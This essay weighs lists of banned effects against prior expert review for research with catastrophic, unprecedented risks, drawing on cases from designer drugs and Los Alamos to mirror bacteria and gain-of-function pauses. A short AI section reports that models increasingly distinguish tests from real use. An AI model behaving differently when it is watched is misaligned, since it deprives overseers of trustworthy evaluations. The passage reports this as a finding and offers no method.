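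The polymer group presumably understands its material better than any official does, although with unprecedented work that advantage may be small. Its limited ability to pay is a far bigger problem. Suppose the group owns $10 million in assets and its experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1,000 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the group's expected payment is only $10, since it can't pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance wouldn't close the gap, because no insurer could pay such a claim either.

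After a bad enough catastrophe, there may be no court left to hear the case. Even after a milder one, the victims might be unable to show which laboratory caused it. A government could punish near misses, such as a small leak, but this would encourage care only with dangers that give some warning.

Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Implant makers have assets to lose, so the threat affects them. Liability could therefore deter cautious, solvent firms while having little effect on a small group that might end the world.

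A tax in advance would avoid the need to collect money after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman analyse a tax on using the technology, charged before any disaster. They leave out taxes imposed afterwards, partly because those may not be credible. The ideal tax equals the expected damage that the user would not otherwise bear. With a possible loss of $1,000 trillion, it would be about $1 million for a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe and $1,000 for one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities applies to the polymer group's project, so nobody can tell which tax it owes.

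## Can lists or reviewers recognise a danger without precedent?

Prior approval makes a catastrophe less likely only if reviewers catch dangers that a list misses. The gap s − k represents this difference in the inequality that compares the two rules. Nobody can measure it directly, because there is no record of unprecedented catastrophes to count. The indirect evidence includes a long record of chemists getting around lists of forbidden drugs and a few well-documented cases in which scientists had to decide whether something new could end the world.

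### Drugs designed to miss the list

Drug laws have traditionally named the molecules they forbid. A chemist can therefore swap one group of atoms in a banned drug for another and sell a substance that has much the same effect but isn't on the list. UNODC (2026), the United Nations drugs office, had counted 1,525 of these "new psychoactive substances" by August, from reports by 155 countries and territories. Laboratories first reported 110 of them in 2025 and 2026.

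Governments add new drugs to their lists, but the average new drug lasts less than two years in a national market, so sellers may have dropped it by the time governments ban it. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 on the market in 2024. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) describes a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch to new ingredients and newer drugs to stay ahead of the law. The agency's early warning system reported 50 new substances in 2025, about one a week.

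Banning whole chemical families is an improvement on banning substances one at a time, but it doesn't cover substitutes from other families. China banned the nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids, in July 2025. Afterwards UNODC saw more detections of orphines, a different group of synthetic opioids. The most common orphine, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl in laboratory studies, and 10 countries have reported it. Cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, so China's ban can't be the whole explanation for the increase, but producers evidently had a substitute available.

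This record makes lists look worse than they would be for most research. Drug producers read the list to find ways around it, whereas the group with the self-copying polymer isn't trying to get around anything. The drug market is a better guide to what a company would do with a very profitable project near the edge of a definition.

The danger was also unsurprising, since it is well known that a new opioid may stop people breathing. The lists failed because legislators named specific molecules instead of the effects they wanted to prevent.

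### New Zealand bans everything until approved

New Zealand tried the opposite default in 2013. Shops there, often corner stores, were selling between 200 and 300 unregulated substances, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives*. The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* covers anything capable of producing a psychoactive effect, except substances covered by other laws, such as alcohol, medicines and controlled drugs. It prohibits every such product "on a precautionary basis" until an authority is satisfied that the risk to users is low, so a chemist can't avoid the ban by slightly altering a molecule.

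The authority has never given a product full approval. While officials were writing the regulations, manufacturers could get interim approval for products they already sold. The New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* describes an under-resourced authority that made few decisions and "all but seized up" from January 2014. In May 2014, Parliament cancelled the interim approvals, and shops had to return their stock.

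The same amendment stopped the authority's expert committee from using animal tests as evidence that a product is safe, though the committee may still use foreign animal tests as evidence that a product is dangerous. Nobody yet has an acceptable substitute for animal testing, so applicants cannot meet the standard. Far North District Council's *Review Research Report Psychoactive Substances Local Approved Products Policy* (April 2026) found that there were still no approved products. The authority had issued licences for research, but nobody had applied for one to manufacture, wholesale or retail.

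Illegal sales continued. Seizures of synthetic cannabis rose from 105 in 2014 to 501 in 2017, and officials provisionally attributed 40 to 45 deaths to psychoactive substances. A review by the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2019) concluded that the Act had not achieved its purpose of protecting health and minimising harm. The foreword to *Safer drug laws for Aotearoa New Zealand* (Kolodziej, Judge and colleagues, 2025) calls the Act a promising law that became "hamstrung to the point of uselessness".

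A global enforcer could presumably have shut down the illegal market, so that failure may not recur under one. The Act also solved the problem of definition, since it covered new drugs without anyone having to recognise them first. But it provides no evidence on whether reviewers can identify the dangerous ones, because under the permanent rules they never had a product to judge. An authority that approves nothing blocks every dangerous project (s = 1) and every harmless one too.

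### Could a bomb burn the atmosphere?

Los Alamos during the Second World War provides better evidence about reviewers. The physicists designing the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Manhattan Project physicists satisfied themselves that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere before they tested one in July 1945. Three of them, including Edward Teller, set out the argument in a 1946 report. A fire spreads only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would produce with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used values well on the high side, assuming for example that two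 nuclei react whenever they touch.

The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". At around a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required burning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel with perfect efficiency, whereas the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

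The public had similar worries, especially about the US Navy's plan to explode a bomb under water. Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, answered them in a magazine article and called the concern "very well taken". In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the sea would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the sea contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

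This was a good review because the physicists could describe exactly how the disaster would happen and put a limit on any number they didn't know. Chemists could try the same approach with the polymer by comparing how fast it copies itself with how fast sunlight, waves and microbes break it up. If it broke up a thousand times faster than it grew, even on pessimistic assumptions, there would be little to worry about. The chemists' job would be harder than the physicists', because the sea is much more complicated than a ball of hot nitrogen.

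The United States had exploded five atomic bombs by the time of the 1946 report, but the report's last page still mentions a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It recommends further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

No outside body checked the reasoning before the first test. The people who wanted to run the test also decided that it was safe. They were right, which is more reassuring about their physics than about the procedure.

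### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Particle colliders raised the question again, because critics feared that the collisions could create a black hole, strange matter that would convert the Earth into more strange matter, or a bubble of "true vacuum", a lower-energy state of space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The usual answer is that cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions on the Moon and elsewhere, and the Moon has survived them.

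Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists used a version of this argument to estimate the risk from strange matter. They put it at less than two in a billion for each year of operation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the chance that matters, you also have to consider the possibility that the argument is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

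P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so you give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, you put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The risk of disaster with a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all of the total risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

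The chance that a safety report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The Brookhaven argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

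The safety argument had a flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if collisions like these destroyed most planets, the survivors would see much the same reassuring evidence as we do. They corrected for this by using the age of the Earth relative to other planets, and got a risk below one in a trillion a year. The machine was safe after all, but it had been running for five years on a faulty argument that its expert reviewers had accepted.

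The later review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was better built because each argument covered the case in which the earlier ones failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

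If each of the three had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong would be one in a billion. But mistakes by the same two people using related physics are probably related, which would make the true figure higher. Their paper sensibly gave no probability of disaster. However, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, and nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

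This is awkward for any approval body that deals with catastrophes. On the figures used earlier, the polymer is worth permitting only if the chance of catastrophe is below two in a billion. If the chemists produce an excellent safety argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the reviewers should approve the polymer only if they think the chance of catastrophe would be below two in a million if the argument were flawed, and it is hard to see how they could know that.

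Ord and colleagues argue, much as Gardiner might, that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no proof that doing so is harmless can be perfect. They say a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so the risks of dropping it and of holding on to it cancel out. The polymer does have a plausible way to destroy the world, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

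They advise having other people repeat the calculations, looking for separate arguments that reach the same conclusion, and appointing a second team to attack the first team's case. An approval body could require all of this, which laboratories tend not to do voluntarily. People who hope to hear that their machine is safe are likely to stop checking when they get that answer, so independence is probably the most useful thing an outside reviewer adds.

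### What the bomb designers left out

In March 1954, less than eight years after the report on the atmosphere, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the about 6 that Los Alamos had predicted. Bostrom uses it as an example of a hidden flaw in expert calculations.

The designers had ignored the isotope lithium-7. They had allowed for lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and made the explosion much bigger. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

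Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left a reaction out. The designers were among the world's best physicists, had plenty of money, and knew the stakes were high. A panel of reviewers would probably have come from the same small group with security clearances, and might well have shared the assumption.

A reviewer who knew nothing about lithium-7 could also have exposed the mistake by asking the routine question of whether anyone had measured what each ingredient does when very fast neutrons hit it. The physicists who studied the atmosphere had in effect asked themselves this, and had assumed the worst wherever they lacked a measurement. The designers of Castle Bravo tried to estimate the most likely yield rather than the largest possible one, and were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If the 1946 report had used best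 guesses instead of pessimistic ones, an error of that size in the wrong direction would have wiped out its smallest margin.

### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror-image cells, which don't exist. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working towards making one.

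Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which show promise as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody can yet make a whole mirror cell, and the group thought it would take at least another decade.

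The group reasoned that immune systems might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, because they recognise and destroy bacteria largely using molecules that fit the normal forms. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't reproduce in it, and the microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it. It could still live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol. It might therefore spread through soil and water with few enemies, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody try to create a mirror bacterium or fund the attempt unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

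Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. Few wanted to build a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about earlier steps. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make it easier to manufacture mirror proteins for medicine, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

Researchers in the field noticed the problem, gave up work that some of them had looked forward to, and warned everyone else, years before the danger could exist. No approval body had asked them to do this, which is some evidence against needing one. A list would also have been enough in this case once the warning came out, because an authority could have added mirror bacteria to it.

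It is less clear whether an approval body would have noticed the danger sooner. The US National Science Foundation funded early work towards a mirror cell in 2019, after its usual review of scientific quality. A panel that reviews one proposal at a time mostly sees harmless steps. To find the danger, immunologists, ecologists and chemists had to examine the end result together, and their technical report ran to about 300 pages. Few panels would do that for a single application, although a permanent authority could have staff who did only that.

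We know about this case because the group noticed the danger and warned others. Scientists may have overlooked similar dangers, and we would have no record of them. The group was also lucky to have time to discuss the danger, because making a mirror cell would take skilled people many years of expensive work. They would not have had that time if one laboratory could make one in an afternoon.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks people could recognise unprecedented dangers systematically. He objects to Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn blindly from an urn. He argues that technologies depend on one another in ways engineers can work out, so researchers should map possible technologies, find the dangerous ones, and leave them alone. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to the driver but is routine for a mechanic.

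The warning about mirror bacteria is the sort of result Ćirković hopes for from a map of ways to destroy the world. But a mechanic learns how cars fail from thousands of broken ones, and nobody has comparable experience with destroyed worlds. Ćirković argues against giving up on the map by citing famous experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright on flying from New York to Paris. However, experts like these would also be drawing the map, and they could wrongly rule out real dangers. A good map would also have to be kept very secure, since it would describe ways to destroy the world.

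### AI models as examination candidates

Anthropic's Mythos looked like a sudden new danger in April 2026, so the government responded hurriedly. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball wrote that the model was "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power used to train it. People had been forecasting expert hacking by AI for years, and it featured prominently in the AI Action Plan that Ball helped write at the White House in 2025.

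If he is right, a list would have covered this danger. An authority could have listed "able to break into important computer systems" long before any model met that description. Somebody would still have had to test each new model against it, but the testers would have known what to look for.

Ball doubts that a licensing body could do much more than this, because he thinks the risks from a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single body to grasp. The same worry is fair for reviewers of research, since the immunologists who were essential to recognising the danger of mirror bacteria would have been no help with lithium-7.

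Testing AI has a further weakness that testing the polymer in a tank does not. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes passing a test less informative.

### Which dangers would review catch?

Some dangers are of a foreseeable type. For example, people can describe the harm that a new opioid or hacking by AI would cause without knowing which molecule or model will cause it. A list of forbidden effects, with inspectors to test whatever might qualify, should catch most of these dangers, so full review of every proposal would add fairly little. The exception is a project whose effects are hard to predict before it starts, because someone has to predict the effects before the list can be applied.

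Other dangers, such as mirror bacteria, the extra yield of Castle Bravo and probably the polymer, can be foreseen only with effort. Reviewers could recognise these much better than a list could, provided that they have the right experts, enough time and the power to order measurements. The cases suggest that they would sometimes succeed. The physicists were right about the atmosphere and wrong about lithium-7, and the Brookhaven reviewers reached the right answer with a faulty argument. These cases are too few to give a success rate, and they involve unusually able people working on questions that they knew were important. A panel tired from reviewing dozens of applications a week would presumably do worse.

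The invented example for the inequality assumed that reviewers catch 30 percentage points more of all dangers than a list does. If nearly all of that improvement comes from dangers that take effort to foresee, and these make up half of the total, reviewers would have to catch about 60 percentage points more of them than a list does. That seems optimistic for ordinary peer review. A well-funded authority that spent months on each serious case might achieve it, but could handle only a few projects.

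Finally, there are dangers that nobody can foresee at the time. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young. He didn't know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, and neither did anyone who might have checked his work. A reviewer is no better than a list at recognising a danger of this sort. Physicists found out about radioactivity after Henri Becquerel left uranium salts in a drawer with a photographic plate in 1896, which no sensible authority would have refused him permission to do.

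## What does prior approval do to science?

Becquerel planned to leave uranium salts in the sun on top of a wrapped photographic plate, to see whether sunlight made them emit something like X-rays. The weather was bad, so he put them in a drawer. After a few cloudy days he developed the plate anyway and found a strong image on it. Developing a plate that had been sitting in the dark wasn't part of the original experiment, and he might not have bothered if he had needed an authority's permission to change the plan.

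Nobody can count the discoveries that approval prevents, so economists have studied cases where a government changed the rules for one kind of research or product but not for a similar kind. These cases are all imperfect tests of default-deny, because some of the rules restricted funding or access to laboratories without requiring permission for individual projects, and something else usually changed at the same time.

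### Stem cells and federal money

The American biologist James Thomson isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. They can turn into any type of cell in the body, which made them exciting for medicine, but isolating them destroyed embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep renewing themselves). It would not pay for creating or studying new lines, though scientists could still do both with private or state money.

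For anyone who depended on federal grants, the new rule worked like a list of approved materials. It was also the field's first clear route to federal money, since the Clinton administration had invited applications in 2000 but made no grants. Scientists had hoped for much better, so many saw the rule as a restriction.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern tried to measure the effect of the stem-cell policy. They took 16 important papers from before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separating authors in the United States from authors elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had also begun to grow quickly in 1998, and no new rule affected it. If American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

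In 2002–2007, the amount of American research that built on the 16 papers was on average 41 per cent lower than the comparison with work in other countries would predict. The gap was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then 29 per cent over the next four years. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The 25 leading American universities had an average shortfall of about 33 per cent and had almost caught up soon after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. It could afford to keep this work physically separate from federally funded work, as the rule required. Other American institutions had a shortfall of about 46 per cent and did not fully recover in the period studied. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then held up, presumably because the colleagues had easier access to money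 and cells.

The timing is a problem for this account. The gap was already 51 per cent in 2001, but Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most of that year's papers must have come from work that began before the August announcement. They suggest that uncertainty deterred scientists after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the pending applications. That is plausible, but their method can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of earlier uncertainty about it.

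Counting citations would also miss scientists who went in a completely new direction and had no reason to cite the 16 papers, and that sort of work matters most here. The study measures America's position relative to other countries, so some of the missing research may have happened abroad.

Most of the approved stem cell lines had been grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them much less useful for treating people. Nobody could add better lines to the list, because only lines created before a fixed date qualified.

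Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his "effort in this field" because raising private money and equipping a separate laboratory took too much time. A count of refusals would not have included him, because no official had refused him anything.

### The price of handling anthrax

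In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. No American law prohibited him from having them. The supplier became suspicious only when he rang to complain that they were late.

In 1996, Congress ordered a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents, and laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people. New laws then required registration just to possess a select agent, and background checks on everyone with access. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 sites had clearance.

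These rules are default-deny for anyone who wants to work with a listed organism, but officials mostly approve the people and the building, and only occasionally the experiment. A cleared scientist with a strange new idea about anthrax can usually pursue it without separate approval. The burden of the rules is therefore better evidence about the effects of security than about the effects of reviewing research proposals.

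*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a control. *Klebsiella* is a common cause of hospital infections that isn't on the list of regulated agents. After 2002, the regulated fields had more papers and more new authors, but each paper cost much more. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives the figures.

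| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper rose by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't have caused the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. If the rules caused all of that relative increase, they added about $240,000 to each anthrax paper and $57,000 to each Ebola paper. The $100,000 per review (c) in the earlier example falls between these two figures.

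They probably caused much less. Morse points out that the study didn't consider the type of research being done, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of experiments on them in high-security laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants, though this presumably affected *Klebsiella* research as well. Morse had co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he wasn't neutral, but his objection is a good one. The government had also poured money into these fields after the attacks, and a sudden increase in funding may well lower the number of papers per dollar for a while, even without new rules.

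One result fits the paperwork explanation rather badly. Americans wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign scientists after 2002, but according to Dias and colleagues the decline was in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules should have affected that work least. Joint papers on Ebola increased.

In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an American army laboratory, says it took her about a month to get access to the highest-security area in 1998. By 2010, a new colleague needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a German institute's sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The army had added its own rules, so the laws weren't responsible for all of the delay. But work on the virus might have protected other soldiers, and the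 delay made it less likely to do so in time.

The rules may also have caused permanent losses. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes rather than register them when the rules were introduced. The evidence is anecdotal, and some collections were already short of money.

The benefit to the country is even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents, and carriers lost one out of 3,412 shipments. There are no comparable figures from before the rules, so these don't show whether the rules helped. Anyone with some training can also collect many of the listed organisms from nature. Investigators concluded that the 2001 spores probably came from a federal laboratory, where an insider would have had clearance anyway.

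Scientists complained a lot about the rules but largely accepted the need for them. About 40 per cent of those surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research money for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these organisms.

### Who wants to go first?

Studies of medical devices come closer to measuring what approval does to novelty, because the regulator reviews each product. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than the second, which means waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimates that the extra delay adds up to more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

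Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell when the regulator published guidelines on what it wanted to see. The first applicant apparently has to wait while the regulator works out which tests matter, and its competitors then benefit from the answer. This supports Dean Ball's complaint that officials struggle to approve AI models without a standard. It is also discouraging for the polymer group, which would be the first applicant in its field and may be the only one.

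A company that expects this treatment may prefer to let someone else go first. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, smaller developers were less likely to be pioneers. They may have been short of money for other reasons, but a seven-month wait is worse for a company with one product than for one with fifty.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved some types of medical device to lighter review. More and better new technologies emerged in those types than in types whose review stayed the same. The increase was particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms, which suggests that the stricter rules had been keeping them out.

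But the FDA chose which devices to move, and it presumably chose ones it understood well after years of use. The study is therefore good evidence for relaxing approval once experience has accumulated, but much weaker evidence about devices nobody has used before.

Established firms may also help keep the barrier to new products high. *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017), a GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary generally hostile to prior approval, borrows a distinction from the lawyer Peter Huber. An "exorcist" agency looks for dangerous products already on sale, so it has to fight powerful companies. A "gatekeeper" agency keeps new products out, so its opponents are weak newcomers, while powerful companies support it and may even lobby to increase its budget.

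In science, too, a famous laboratory with a full-time compliance officer might come to like a rule that delays its younger rivals, and its director is the kind of person an authority would ask to serve on a review panel. This advantage can arise without lobbying. In stem-cell research, Harvard could find donors when smaller universities often couldn't.

### Thalidomide and the missing drugs

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies around the world were born with severe defects, often with very short or missing limbs.

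An American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. At the time, a drug could go on sale by default if the FDA didn't object within sixty days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak. She kept replying that the application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. She later saw reports of nerve damage, but nobody had yet connected the drug with birth defects. By the time German doctors did so in late 1961, she had kept it off the American market for more than a year.

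The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide is probably the best case for prior approval anywhere in medicine. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, didn't have to predict the harm, only to insist on evidence and wait while facts came in from countries that had allowed the drug. Meanwhile, the company had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors, which the law allowed as research, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the United States. Because approval was required for sale but not for this research, it did not prevent the harm done during the research.

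Congress responded with a 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective. The law also gave the FDA more control over human trials and ended the rule that let a company sell a new drug if the agency didn't object in time.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the 1962 drug law had affected the number of new drugs in the United States. American companies had introduced a little over 40 a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He used the relationship between market size and new drugs before the law to predict that companies would have introduced roughly 40 a year without it. He therefore attributed nearly all of the fall of about 60 per cent to the law. He also argued that few of the earlier drugs had been useless, so patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from better testing.

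Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and was already falling when the law passed. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made companies more careful even without the law. A simple count also treats a slightly altered antihistamine as equal to a new class of antibiotic. Peltzman had no comparison group that was not subject to the law, and later studies that used other countries for comparison attributed only part of the fall to the law.

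Even if Peltzman's estimate were right, it would measure the effect of Congress demanding more proof and removing the deadline, not the effect of prior approval itself, which American drugs had needed in some form since 1938. This suggests that the burden of proof and what happens when the regulator doesn't respond can matter as much as whether approval is required. Some of the missing drugs would also have been harmful or useless, so they shouldn't all count as false refusals.

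### A pause on making viruses worse

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for them to catch through the air. (SARS and MERS are lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Such experiments are meant to prevent pandemics and can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but an accident could start a pandemic. The decision also followed a summer in which one government laboratory mishandled anthrax and another found forgotten vials of smallpox.

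The pause stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so one way to test treatments is to adapt the virus until it makes mice ill. That makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, so the pause's criteria covered this work even though its purpose was protective. Officials corrected this fairly quickly for some projects, no doubt partly because the scientists were already doing the work and could explain what had stopped, which nobody could have done for a proposal that hadn't been written.

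The government replaced the pause in December 2017 with a review of individual projects before funding. In 2018, the reviewers approved two influenza projects that had been on hold for about four years. Only a handful of projects went through this review in its first five years. Such work may have become rare, or the trigger for review may have missed some of it.

On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and ended it in countries such as China. The order defines this research by its effects, which include making a germ more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, where the consequences for society could be significant. Scientists who break the rules and their institutions can lose access to federal life-science grants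 for up to five years.

A university lawyer who isn't sure whether a project is covered has to think about every other life scientist on the campus, which is a strong reason to avoid anything near the boundary. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, where researchers routinely grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops.

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The suspension had no end date of its own, so the delay extended it without anyone having to decide that the research was too dangerous.

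The 2014 pause was too small for the kind of statistical analysis that Furman and colleagues used. It also restricted only federal funding, although the government asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. Both episodes show that an effects-based trigger can reach experiments that no list of organisms would mention, but that it also covers work by people trying to defeat the same diseases.

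### When the result isn't in the plan

Reviewers approve a research plan, but discoveries are often not part of the plan. In 2001, Australian scientists published the results of an attempt to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, a serious pest in Australia. They had added a gene for an immune-system signal to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that are naturally resistant to mousepox, and many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the same change might have a similar effect on smallpox.

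Reviewers would have seen a sensible plan for pest control. An unusually good panel might have asked how the gene would affect a mouse's defences. Otherwise, the danger would have appeared only after the authority had approved the research and stopped reviewing it.

An authority could limit its permission to what the application describes. The mousepox team would then have had to stop and ask when the mice died, which seems right. But Becquerel would have had to stop too, and so would thousands of others each year whose puzzling results meant nothing. If permission instead covers whatever a team finds, scientists are free to follow their curiosity, even when it leads to another result as dangerous as the mousepox one.

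Funders have tried something in between. In 2016, the NIH decided that some coronavirus research by EcoHealth Alliance, an American group working with a laboratory in Wuhan, was outside the pause. It attached a condition: if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the team had to stop and report it. In 2021, the NIH said that the group had failed to report promptly a result in which an altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. (The NIH also said that the viruses in that experiment were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it.)

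Ordinary surprises don't trigger a limit like this, so it burdens research much less than requiring a new application for each one. It would suit the polymer group, which could agree to stop if its material copied itself faster than predicted. But somebody has to work out in advance which quantity to measure, and someone outside the team should probably measure it.

### A rule for everything new

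Each of these rules applied to one field, so researchers could move to another. Some stem-cell researchers could switch to mouse cells or adult human cells. When Furman and colleagues used that neighbouring research as their comparison group, American embryonic stem-cell work showed a clear lag only in 2002 and 2003, perhaps because the rule had affected both. A scientist who leaves a restricted field usually does original work in another one. Under a rule that covered all unprecedented work, scientists could move only to work that has a precedent.

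The share of harmless projects lost (f) might therefore be larger than these studies suggest. If it were 40 per cent instead of the 10 per cent assumed earlier, and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify prior approval would rise from about 4 to about 16 in a billion. That is still a tiny risk, but these cases provide no direct evidence on whether the real risk is higher or lower.

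A general rule would probably also come without much research funding. Anthrax research grew under heavy regulation because Congress was paying for it, and Harvard's donors were keen on stem cells. An odd idea in an obscure branch of chemistry has no such sponsor. But an authority that covered every field could learn to approve routine cases in a few days, and the average delay might be much shorter than the pioneers of medical devices experienced.

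Prior approval would also change how scientists describe their work. Grant applicants now often exaggerate how original their ideas are. If original work had to wait a year for approval, they would instead describe their ideas as minor variations on published work, and some of these descriptions would be accurate. The authority would then receive fewer applications and might conclude that it was doing little harm.

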